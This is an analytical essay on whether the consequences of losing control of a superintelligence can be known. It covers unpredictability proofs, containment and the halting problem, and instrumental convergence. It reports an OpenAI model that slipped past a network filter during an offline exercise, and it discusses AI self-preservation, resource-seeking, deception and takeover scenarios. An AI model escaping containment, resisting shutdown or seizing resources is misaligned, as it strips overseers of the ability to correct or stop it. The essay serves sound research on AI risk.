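# Whether the outcome of losing control of a superintelligence is unknowable, and what that implies for judging the risk

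## What it means to lose control of a superintelligence, and what "unknowable" can mean

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and persuasion. Many researchers worry that people could lose control of such a system. A common reply is that nobody can know what would happen if they did. Some who say this take it as a reason to fear the technology more, others take it as a reason to fear it less, and others think it proves nothing either way. Assessing these views requires care with two terms, because writers use "loss of control" for several different events and use "unknowable" even more loosely.

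In *ASI existential risk*, a talk on why experts disagree so sharply about artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) uses the term to mean systems that outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. Physics, economics and the limits of computation would still constrain them. Current systems already outperform people at some intellectual work and do worse at the rest. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that it is getting harder to understand exactly how capable they are.

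The question has also become practical. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service during an exercise meant to run on an offline copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company resumed training on October 1 with tighter security, as Reuters reported in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

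### What counts as losing control

Human oversight means that people watch what an AI system does and have the means to step in. Oversight is an activity and control is an ability, so one can lapse while the other survives. A night guard who falls asleep has stopped overseeing the warehouse but still has the keys. In a similar case at OpenAI, the company had assumed that a model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The restrictions had a hole, but staff could still stop the run, and did.

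Loss of control, in the sense relevant here, means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Some definitions omit the last condition. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as coming from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which doesn't require the loss to be permanent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is stricter and requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed definitions in laws, policy papers and research and found no consensus on whether the AI has to be smarter than humans, whether what is lost is control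 or oversight, or whether anyone can get it back. Definitions from older industries offered little help. In aviation, for example, the phrase can mean that an aircraft has strayed from its intended flight path, which pilots often correct.

Some of these definitions already include an answer to the question. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) place loss of control at the point where developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system's behavior. If unpredictability is part of the definition, finding that an out-of-control AI is hard to predict tells us nothing new. Stix and colleagues build in the opposite assumption at the top of their scale. They call harm that people can contain fairly easily a "deviation", great damage that people can contain only with difficulty "bounded" loss of control,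 and permanent events of the utmost severity, such as human extinction, "strict" loss of control. The outcome of strict loss of control is therefore terrible by definition. Both groups had good reasons for their choices, since the first was grading evidence and the second was helping officials sort emergencies. But to ask what can be known about the aftermath, we need a definition that leaves open both what the system does next and how people fare.

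*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic complaint that even people who write about loss of control at length seldom say what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or to "set and get goals" for short. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise. Luck does not count either, so a lottery winner was not in control of the draw.

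Chin and colleagues observe that most writers mean losing control of the AI itself, while what people ultimately care about is things like food, friendship and working courts. Controlling the AI does not guarantee these, just as a good harvest does not feed a farmer who cannot cook. If people swamp the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, for example, a society may lose control of justice even though no AI has escaped human control. Chin and colleagues also allow that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Control in their sense comes in degrees and depends on whose control is meant and over what, and they think people were losing it in various ways long before anyone built a capable AI.

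That is a much broader notion than most people have in mind when they worry about superintelligence. The narrow notion suits the present question better, because it describes the event whose consequences are supposed to be unknowable. Still, Chin and colleagues rightly point out that writers often imply that losing control of the AI leads to losing control of the world, "even though it is not always clear how this would happen concretely". Nielsen thinks it is a fallacy to treat control over a superintelligence as safety from it, since the danger lies in the power such a system confers, and humans in full control could use that power to ruin everything. Keeping control therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Losing control also doesn't bring a bad outcome by definition, and it leaves open how people would fare, from extinction to a comfortable life without influence.

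How control is lost also affects how much we can know about what follows. The Singapore definition covers control that people passively cede as well as control that AI systems actively undermine in pursuit of their own goals. If an AI has resisted correction by its overseers, that is a clue to what it might do later. There may be no such clue if officials and companies handed over one decision after another because the AI was usually right. Uuk and colleagues consider only the active, power-seeking case, because it is harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that "merely behaves unpredictably".

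### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

Arguments about danger often rest on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a friend offers to pay $12 if a fair die lands on six and wants $1.20 if it lands on anything else. The expected value of a throw is

(1/6 × $12) + (5/6 × −$1.20) = $2 − $1 = $1.

Over many throws, the bet earns an average of about a dollar per throw. Calculating this requires a list of possible outcomes, with a value and a probability for each. People who say the future is unknowable may mean that the probabilities are missing, or that the list of outcomes is itself incomplete.

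In known risk, such as a roll of dice, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known. Much of the research on how well people reason under uncertainty took place in this setting. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes the typical experiment, in which participants draw balls from urns or cards from a deck with known probabilities, and notes the critics' objection that uncertainty outside the laboratory is often hard to treat so neatly.

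A small change to the urn shows why. Suppose it holds a hundred red and black balls in undisclosed proportions, and drawing a red ball wins $10 while drawing a black one wins nothing. All the possible outcomes are known, but the probability *p* of drawing red could be anything from 0 to 1, so the expected value, $10 × *p*, could be anything from $0 to $10. Having known outcomes with unknown probabilities is called ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Many people would set *p* to one half, but whether that is justified is disputed.

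Unawareness is worse, because nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. A doctor who prescribes a new drug may have good figures for nausea and headaches. If the drug also damages patients' hearing ten years later, and nobody has imagined that it might, the doctor's calculation leaves out hearing loss. It still produces an answer, and nothing about that answer looks wrong. An unsuspected benefit would be left out in the same way. Such unimagined outcomes are known as "unknown unknowns", and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that phrase in explaining why it is hard to predict whether today's safeguards will hold against more capable systems.

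There are no past cases of losing control of a superintelligence from which to calculate odds, as there are with dice. The uncertainty seems to combine ambiguity, because people have named some of the outcomes but disagree about how likely they are, with ignorance, because they have presumably failed to think of others. Research on present-day systems illustrates the ambiguity. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They add that this label describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability, so it can't be used to calculate the risk.

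### Unknowable in what respect

When someone says that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do to the world, they might mean its actions, its goals, the end result of its actions, or how good or bad that result would be for people. Not knowing one of these does not necessarily mean not knowing the others.

Suppose a visitor to a strange city gets into a taxi and asks for the airport. She cannot predict any of the turns, but she knows where the driver is trying to go and can be fairly confident that they will get there. If the driver ignores her request, she could follow every turn on a map and still have no idea where he means to go. Even if he does take her to the airport, she may not know whether getting there is good for her, because she could be flying to a job she will hate.

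The OpenAI incident was similar, on a small scale. The company knew the task it had set and could find out afterwards where the model had ended up, but its safety case did not cover the step in between, the gap in the filter. However, a developer who knows a model's assigned task may still not know its goals. Pachocki separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to high-level principles when its objectives are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. As machines get smarter, they meet situations less and less like the ones they trained on, and he admits that it can then be hard "to be sure how they will act". A developer might therefore be confident about a system's goals in ordinary use but quite unsure about them once nobody can correct it.

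Someone could know all the facts about an outcome and still be unsure how good it is for people. Two people might agree on exactly what a world run by machines would look like and still disagree about whether it was a loss, and more forecasting would not settle that disagreement. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, argues that control is not always good, because although self-control usually is, control over others may amount to slavery.

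We can be ignorant of each of these things in a different way. Someone might know every goal an AI could have but not how likely each one is (ambiguity), while the AI's ways of pursuing those goals include techniques that no human has thought of (unawareness).

### From "nobody can know" to a conclusion

Nielsen states the shared starting point about as strongly as anyone. He says detailed physical models can plausibly predict the climate, but a superintelligence might act in some decisive way that "we intrinsically can't predict in advance". He borrows the image of an "opaque wall across the future" from the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

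One conclusion is that people should be more concerned. If nobody can foresee what the system will do, nobody can prepare for it or promise that it will be safe, and a mistake might be permanent. Nielsen himself finds the scenarios compelling enough, despite their uncertainties, to warrant deep concern. Uuk and colleagues are more measured. They argue that weak evidence about a possibly irreversible loss does not justify inaction, and they recommend investing in better evaluation without short-term alarm.

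Others conclude that people should worry less, because if nobody can know the outcome, the frightening stories are guesswork too, and guesswork is a poor reason to give up a useful technology. Nielsen describes skeptics who want concrete, direct proof before they worry, and the economist Tyler Cowen has argued that AI should go ahead because the future is unpredictable. Nielsen traces much of the disagreement to how much proof people demand and how far they trust simple models. He compares it to a dispute in the early twentieth century, when the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström disagreed about whether human activity could warm the climate because they believed different simple models.

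Another possible view is that an unknowable outcome supports no conclusion about the risk, because it could be wonderful or dreadful. On this view, people should judge the risk by whatever other evidence they have. This is easy to confuse with the skeptics' position, but someone who was already worried on other grounds would have to stay worried.

All of these conclusions are about how people would fare, while Nielsen's wildcard is about what the AI would do. Getting from unpredictable actions to a judgment about human prospects requires claims about the AI's goals and the results it would bring about. The statement "nobody can know what would happen" is ambiguous about which of these is unknowable.

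## Can anyone predict what a smarter mind will do?

Of the things people call unknowable about a superintelligence, its actions are the strongest candidate. The idea that a lesser mind cannot foresee what a greater one will do seems almost true by definition. Several writers have tried to prove it, but their results are usually narrower than the conclusions people draw from them.

### The story nobody could write

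In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls that in 1962, as a high school senior, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. The only part that interested his younger sister was the chimpanzee that would get the treatment first, so he wrote about the chimpanzee and put off the human hero. When he later tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account of the letter in its article *Vinge's Law*. An author can imagine a chimpanzee with a better memory, but he can't write down the thoughts of someone far cleverer than himself without thinking them first.

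Vinge generalized the point in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would be a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and that science fiction writers felt an "opaque wall" when they tried to extrapolate past it. Yet he still made predictions about what would follow. He thought human extinction was possible, and he argued that nobody could keep such a mind confined. He compared this to being locked in your house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Vinge's argument works without specifying what that advice would be.

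The prisoner in this example only thinks faster, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. A person with enough time could work out what such a mind would think. Arbital credits the novelist Larry Niven with observing that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind, and extra time might not be enough to predict it. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

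The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky condensed Campbell's verdict into a law that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the idea to real life, stating that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who always knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. The principle covers only exact moves, and only in such domains, two limits that people tend to leave out when they say a superintelligence is simply unpredictable.

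### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the same idea into a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of a claim and derives something impossible. Laid out step by step, it runs:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
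4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is weaker than it sounds because he defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" specific actions. A forecaster who got every decision right except one would still count as unable to predict the system. The proof doesn't rule out predicting some of the decisions, just as a beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when the rules allow only one.

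Statistical prediction also remains possible, as Yampolskiy himself says. Suppose a club player can guess a grandmaster's move 80% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right is 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500. On average the club player would get eight moves wrong, and one bad mistake can lose a game. So a person can predict a stronger player quite well and still be much weaker. The wrong guesses probably come where the grandmaster has seen something the club player has not. If an AI's rare surprising decisions are also its most consequential ones, predicting most of its decisions correctly doesn't give much protection.

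The step from making the same decisions to being as smart is also doubtful. A reader's comment beneath Arbital's article points out that someone could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program with pencil and paper. This would take an absurdly long time but no skill at chess. Someone who had read the grandmaster's private notes could also predict the first ten moves of a game. A prediction can come from reproducing another mind's reasoning or from having information about that mind, and the proof only works for the first kind.

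The proof also does not rule out that people could recognize a good move they could not have found. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. So people might be able to judge an AI's proposals before anyone acts on them, even if they cannot predict them. This matters especially to engineers, because Vinge's Principle implies that whoever builds a more capable system has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do. How far checking can replace prediction depends on whether people can understand the proposals.

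### Tic-tac-toe and the world around it

People sometimes could not predict what a smarter mind would do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all its possible strategies in advance. In the "strong" version, people would not see that a strategy works even if someone showed it to them. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand the idea of running river water over the walls, but could not tell from a sketch that an air conditioner would cool anything, because they would lack the relevant facts about gases and pressure. They could still switch one on and feel the cold air, but trying a plan is a poor way to check it if its effects might be irreversible.

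People can still contain a more intelligent agent in some domains, such as tic-tac-toe. Each of the nine squares holds an X, an O or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and a child can learn to play perfectly. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, agrees that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program line by line and control it fully. His own proof fails here, because a person can match a superintelligence at tic-tac-toe without contradiction. The proof needs a domain where it is possible to exceed human skill, such as chess. Chess is also finite, but Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the number of positions as roughly 10⁴⁴, far too many for anyone to check.

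The safety of a small domain also depends on the domain staying small. A computer that plays tic-tac-toe is a physical object in a complicated world. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a player that uses its transistors as a radio, connects to the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The example is a joke, but OpenAI's offline copy of the web was also supposed to be a closed domain.

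An AI can also surprise people without being smarter than they are. It may find strange strategies by searching among possibilities humans rarely consider, even if it is worse than humans overall. Surprise alone is therefore weak evidence of superior intelligence, and a developer could face unpredictable behavior well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

People disagree about how uncontainable a superintelligence would be in the real world. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, and that we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know all the laws that matter. But we understand some domains well enough to rule things out. Chemists can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Even Nielsen once called it ridiculous to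 say that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, because physics at least excludes some possibilities. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, says he thinks no machine will ever break the laws of physics or compute what no ordinary computer could compute even with unlimited time and memory. These limits are real, but physics still permits a great many things that would be terrible for people, and we understand human psychology, where an AI might look for weaknesses, much less well than chemistry.

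### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue for a limit on prediction that applies however clever the predictor is. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. For example, a program might check each even number above two in turn and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If it is still running after a year, that doesn't show whether it will ever stop. A mathematician might settle this case with a proof, but in the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program and every input.

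Suppose now that somebody has a perfect harm checker, a procedure Harm(R, D) that always reports correctly whether program R will harm people when run on input D. Alfonseca and colleagues define a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I, runs T on I, and then, if T stops, harms people. Running T does no harm in itself, because T has no contact with the outside world. It follows that

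Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T stops on I.

The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem for any T and I. Since no procedure can do that, there is no perfect harm checker.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and can harm people. They conclude that no algorithm can always stop such a machine when it would do harm and let it run when it would not. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim than the theorem.

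The theorem is about the whole set of possible programs, and it does not show that any particular program is unpredictable, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this its main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting AI systems, note that the same reasoning shows there is no general method for telling whether a program will behave like a calculator, yet companies make reliable calculators.

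Alfonseca and colleagues answer that HaltHarm is itself a single program, and no procedure can judge it correctly on every input, because what it does depends on the program it is given. The same might be true of a superintelligence that can run any program. They add that software can be proved safe only if it is of a restricted kind, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics and poverty could not be restricted in this way. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even very hard problems do not require it to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but we don't call people unpredictable in principle for that reason, because they choose what to compute for reasons. CSER seems right, because the ability to run any program creates the difficulty only if the system's harmful acts depend on the results of arbitrary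 programs.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the general impossibility and look for systems to which it does not apply. If a network always stops and takes inputs of L bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ of them. This is impossible in practice, because even 300 bits, less than a line of text, allow about 10⁹⁰ inputs. In their more practical design, a second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one, which guarantees that the combined system never produces an output the judge would reject. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want. The guarantee can also fail once the network runs in a loop as an agent, unless something forces the loop to end.

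Gumbau Mezquita objects that this does not help with a system that rewrites itself. He grants that people could in principle check one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in any feasible time. He then proves that, for a broad class of self-modifications, no algorithm can determine in general whether a program's safety status will stay the same after its next change. He concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. Like the earlier result, the theorem rules out a single method that works for all self-modifying programs, but a developer could still prove that one particular system will only ever make safe changes. Fox goes further and disputes that this family of theorems applies in general to traits such as being contained or moral.

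Prediction could still be difficult. CSER stresses that complex programs can have unintended consequences and that this is a serious source of risk. But this practical difficulty comes from complexity, not from the halting problem, which applies equally to programs with no intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people routinely open apps. Their doubt that the same practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

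Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to close the gap with an argument about individual highly intelligent systems. They claim that no such system can know for certain how its deliberation will end before it has deliberated. If a simple procedure could predict whether the system's actions would be safe, the system could run it on itself and learn the answer without deliberating. They conclude that no such procedure can exist. They defend the first premise as intuitive but don't prove it, and it seems too strong. Someone choosing between pasta and ratatouille may not know which they will pick, but they can be quite sure they will not decide to poison the guests. A safety check needs only the second kind of knowledge. The argument also rules out only predictions made with certainty by procedures simpler than the system itself.

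### Chaos, and steering without a forecast

The arguments so far concern what people can predict about an AI. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, ask what the AI could predict about the world. Their answer rests on chaos, which is the tendency of small errors to grow exponentially in some physical systems. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. If the first measurement is off by δ and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts

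T = log₂(Δ/δ) days.

A forecast stays within the tolerable error for about ten days if its initial error is a thousandth of that. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more days. A forecast for a hundred days ahead would need an initial error of about 10⁻³⁰ of the tolerable one, and no instrument comes close to that. Greater intelligence can improve the instruments and the equations, but it cannot remove the quantum uncertainty in the position and motion of every particle. Heninger and Johnson's main example is the weather, where they say simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

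Heninger and Johnson think some features of chaotic systems can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but the average rainfall for that month is easy to estimate. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson also suspect that parts of human behavior are inherently unpredictable, since single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically. They admit that nobody knows how far this holds for the brain as a whole. If the whole brain does behave chaotically, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

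Chaos also limits how well people can forecast the AI. Even with a perfect copy of its program and time to run it, they would not know what it would do next month, because that depends on what it observes in the meantime, and some of that comes from systems nobody can forecast. The same limit applies to a very simple machine, so it is no reason to think smarter systems are harder to predict.

Several readers objected that an agent can control a system without forecasting it. People deal with the weather by building roofs and carrying umbrellas, and a skilled pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without calculating its path. In the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader answers that nobody can control a system beyond their ability to predict it. This is partly true, but the prediction can cover a very short time. A thermostat relies only on the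 fact that turning on the heating will warm the room in the next few minutes. Because it measures and corrects repeatedly, it can work from a series of easy short forecasts and doesn't need a long one, which would be impossible to make.

Another commenter points out that an agent steering in this way has to keep intervening. If it loses contact with a chaotic system, the system drifts away from where the agent wanted it, so a person whom an AI had been manipulating might recover after some time away from it. Other agents can also push back, and they may need less intelligence to do so if they can respond more quickly. These weaknesses limit what a superintelligence could do from a distance or in a single action, but they would not much hinder one that stayed connected and kept correcting its course. Even without a long forecast, others could foresee some of its effects, just as someone who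 knows a thermostat's setting can say more about the temperature of the room next month than about the weather outside.

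## Can the result be predicted when the actions cannot?

A superintelligence's actions would be much harder to predict than a thermostat's, but their result may be no harder to predict. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure what its actions will achieve. The term is named after Vinge, although the idea contradicts the view that people can know nothing about minds greater than their own.

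### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's example is a game against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, an observer with no idea which it will choose gives each a probability of 5%. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because Deep Blue makes exactly one of the 20 moves, so the events given a 5% probability happen 5% of the time. The forecasts are useless for guessing the next move, but the observer would still take an even bet on Deep Blue to win the game.

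Arbital then introduces RandomBlue, a player that picks each move at random according to the observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's next move. In any position, the observer has the same expectations about both players' next move. Yet he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose to almost anybody.

The observer can hold identical beliefs about every move and opposite beliefs about the result because only Deep Blue's choice depends on which moves are good. The 5% figures reflect the observer's ignorance of which moves those are. Suppose a game is decided by ten positions, each with 20 possible moves, only one of which avoids defeat, and the observer cannot tell which. If Deep Blue finds the right move 99% of the time, it gets through all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. RandomBlue's chance is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. An observer with unlimited time to calculate would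 work out the saving move each time and give it nearly all the probability. RandomBlue, drawing from those probabilities, would then play well too, and the gap would close.

A surprising move by Deep Blue should raise an observer's estimate of its chance of winning, while a surprising move by RandomBlue should lower it. Suppose a somewhat better observer thinks a quiet knight move would give Deep Blue a 70% chance of winning and a rook sacrifice would give it 20%. He puts the chance of the sacrifice at 1%. If RandomBlue sacrifices the rook, it has randomly drawn a bad move, and its opponent is more likely to win. If Deep Blue sacrifices the rook, it has rated the sacrifice above the knight move and every other option. The knight move may have been worse than it looked, but the sacrifice had to beat all the other moves too. It is therefore most likely much stronger than the observer thought,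 and Deep Blue's opponent is less likely to win than he believed before the move.

This prediction depends on knowing that Deep Blue is better at chess than the observer and that it plays to win. If somebody had secretly reversed its program so that it played to lose, its surprising moves would help its opponent. Deep Blue's programmers could rule this out because they knew the criterion it used to choose moves. Chess also makes it easy to infer what happens to the opponent, since a win for one player is a loss for the other. Outside chess, an AI could achieve its goal without anyone losing, unless that goal conflicts with what people need.

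### When nobody knows the goal

After a loss of control, people might be sure of the AI's ability but have little idea of its goal. *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, says that nobody writes a goal into a modern AI. Developers run a training process that adjusts a network until it performs well, and the network may end up pursuing something that was only correlated with good performance. MIRI thinks trying to guess such a goal in advance is hopeless. Someone who knew only that natural selection favors having descendants would not have guessed that humans would enjoy slapstick comedy or prefer their ice cream frozen.

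People can sometimes recognize means without knowing the end, though. Arbital imagines someone finding a giant alien machine. They might have no idea what it was for, but superconducting cables would suggest that it carried power efficiently from place to place, which is useful for many purposes. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied similar reasoning to AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it under the name instrumental convergence. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case to a wide public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI gives a shorter version. It runs roughly like this:

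1. A superintelligence will pursue goals, in the sense that it will steer the world toward particular outcomes and work around whatever gets in the way.
2. Resources, control and staying switched on are useful for most goals, so it will seek them.
3. Few of the goals it might have include human welfare.
4. It will therefore take what people need, or remove people as a threat, and they will be unable to stop it.

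The argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious. MIRI compares people to the crabgrass that builders clear from a construction site. An AI might use the matter and energy that people need to survive, kill people because they could build a rival AI, or make the planet uninhabitable with the waste heat of its projects. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act. People could also suffer harms less severe than death, and the argument for those outcomes depends on much the same premises.

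Anyone who asks what would happen if people lost control of a superintelligence has already accepted most of the claim that people could not stop it. The disputes are mainly about the AI's goals and what it would do to achieve them.

### Whether an AI would want anything

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Gowers recalls a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in which Gowers mainly argued that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants. He now counts his earlier objections among what he calls "layer-1 arguments", which occur to people when they first think about the issue and already have standard rejoinders. He has not settled on a view and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of one.

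MIRI replies that an AI's behavior can be goal-oriented without the AI having wants in the human sense. The chess program Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent and switches plans when one is blocked, and it needs no feelings to do so. MIRI uses "goal-oriented" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that produce a specific long-term outcome. MIRI adds that such behavior is hard to separate from usefulness, because long projects keep running into obstacles, and finishing one requires being good at getting around them and not giving up.

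This seems enough to answer the objection that Gowers used to make. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) raises a harder objection, that "goal-directed" has more than one meaning and the argument may need an extreme one. The extreme case is a utility maximizer, which always does whatever scores best on a single measure of how good the world is. Such an agent has a reason to control anything that could affect the score. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there is not enough energy for both projects, they are probably in conflict.

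A thermostat is at the other end of the scale. Grace imagines improving it until it controls the windows too, and eventually upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. Many systems could be useful without going nearly that far. A robot might tidy a house reliably by following a huge set of "if X, then Y" reflexes, without looking for new ways to get it tidy. An AI might try to make Walmart profitable much as a good manager would, with forecasts and strategic plans, and never build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains.

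Grace also doubts that the market would push developers to build maximizers. If maximizers tend to cause disasters, they would also cause smaller problems for their users, who would pay for something less zealous. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. Some theorists respond with coherence arguments, which hold that an agent is open to manipulation unless it behaves like a maximizer, so highly capable systems will behave like one. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini of the arguments for catastrophic risk, reports that critics have found this link less straightforward than simple versions of the argument assume.

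Events have settled part of the disagreement. In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which most customers wanted systems that turn an input into an output without pursuing goals. Companies now sell agents that carry out software tasks lasting hours. But these agents may still be like the Walmart manager, stubborn about the task and uninterested in anything beyond it.

How people lose control also affects whether the result can be predicted. An AI that has evaded correction has already worked around one large obstacle, which is some evidence that it is closer to Stockfish than to the house-tidying robot. If people gradually handed over decisions, they would have no such evidence, and the AI that ended up in control might be only a set of reflexes.

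### Useful things and things worth pursuing

Bostrom's list of means that are useful for most goals includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, better technology and more resources. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why keeping one's present goals is on the list. The example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It can judge the change only by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

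But an AI may sometimes have reason to change its goal. Häggström describes a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip-making AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker calculates that agreeing will result in more paperclips, so it changes its goal. Helena Ward and Jen Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, where they argue that being rational about means does not require an agent to keep its goals.

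A more general objection is that something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take. To find out which means are worth pursuing, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia with desires picked at random from all possible desires. He asks whether, if Sia has *n* options, a particular one has a better than 1/*n* chance of being the rational choice. A Sia that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a stockpile of resources, and gathering one would delay the milk.

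Gallow finds that even if Sia's desires are random, it would lean toward acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or leave it more choices later. For example, one door might lead to a single outcome and another to a room where Sia can pick any of nine. Each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, so it has a nine in ten chance of taking the second door. Gallow insists that favoring more choices is not the same as seeking power. The nine outcomes could, for instance, be nine flavors of ice cream. But the two overlap in some decisions, since an AI that people have switched off has no further choices. Gallow found no bias toward the rest of Bostrom's list and concludes that the biases he did find give at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe.

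Bales and colleagues object that developers' intentions and training data will constrain an AI's desires, so nobody will pick them at random. The relevant question is whether power would serve the goals that future systems actually have. In an online exchange about a draft, Gallow agreed that this was the right point to challenge but asked his critics which probabilities they would use instead. His request is fair, because anyone who says that most goals lead to power-seeking has to say what "most" means, and random choice is the most obvious reading.

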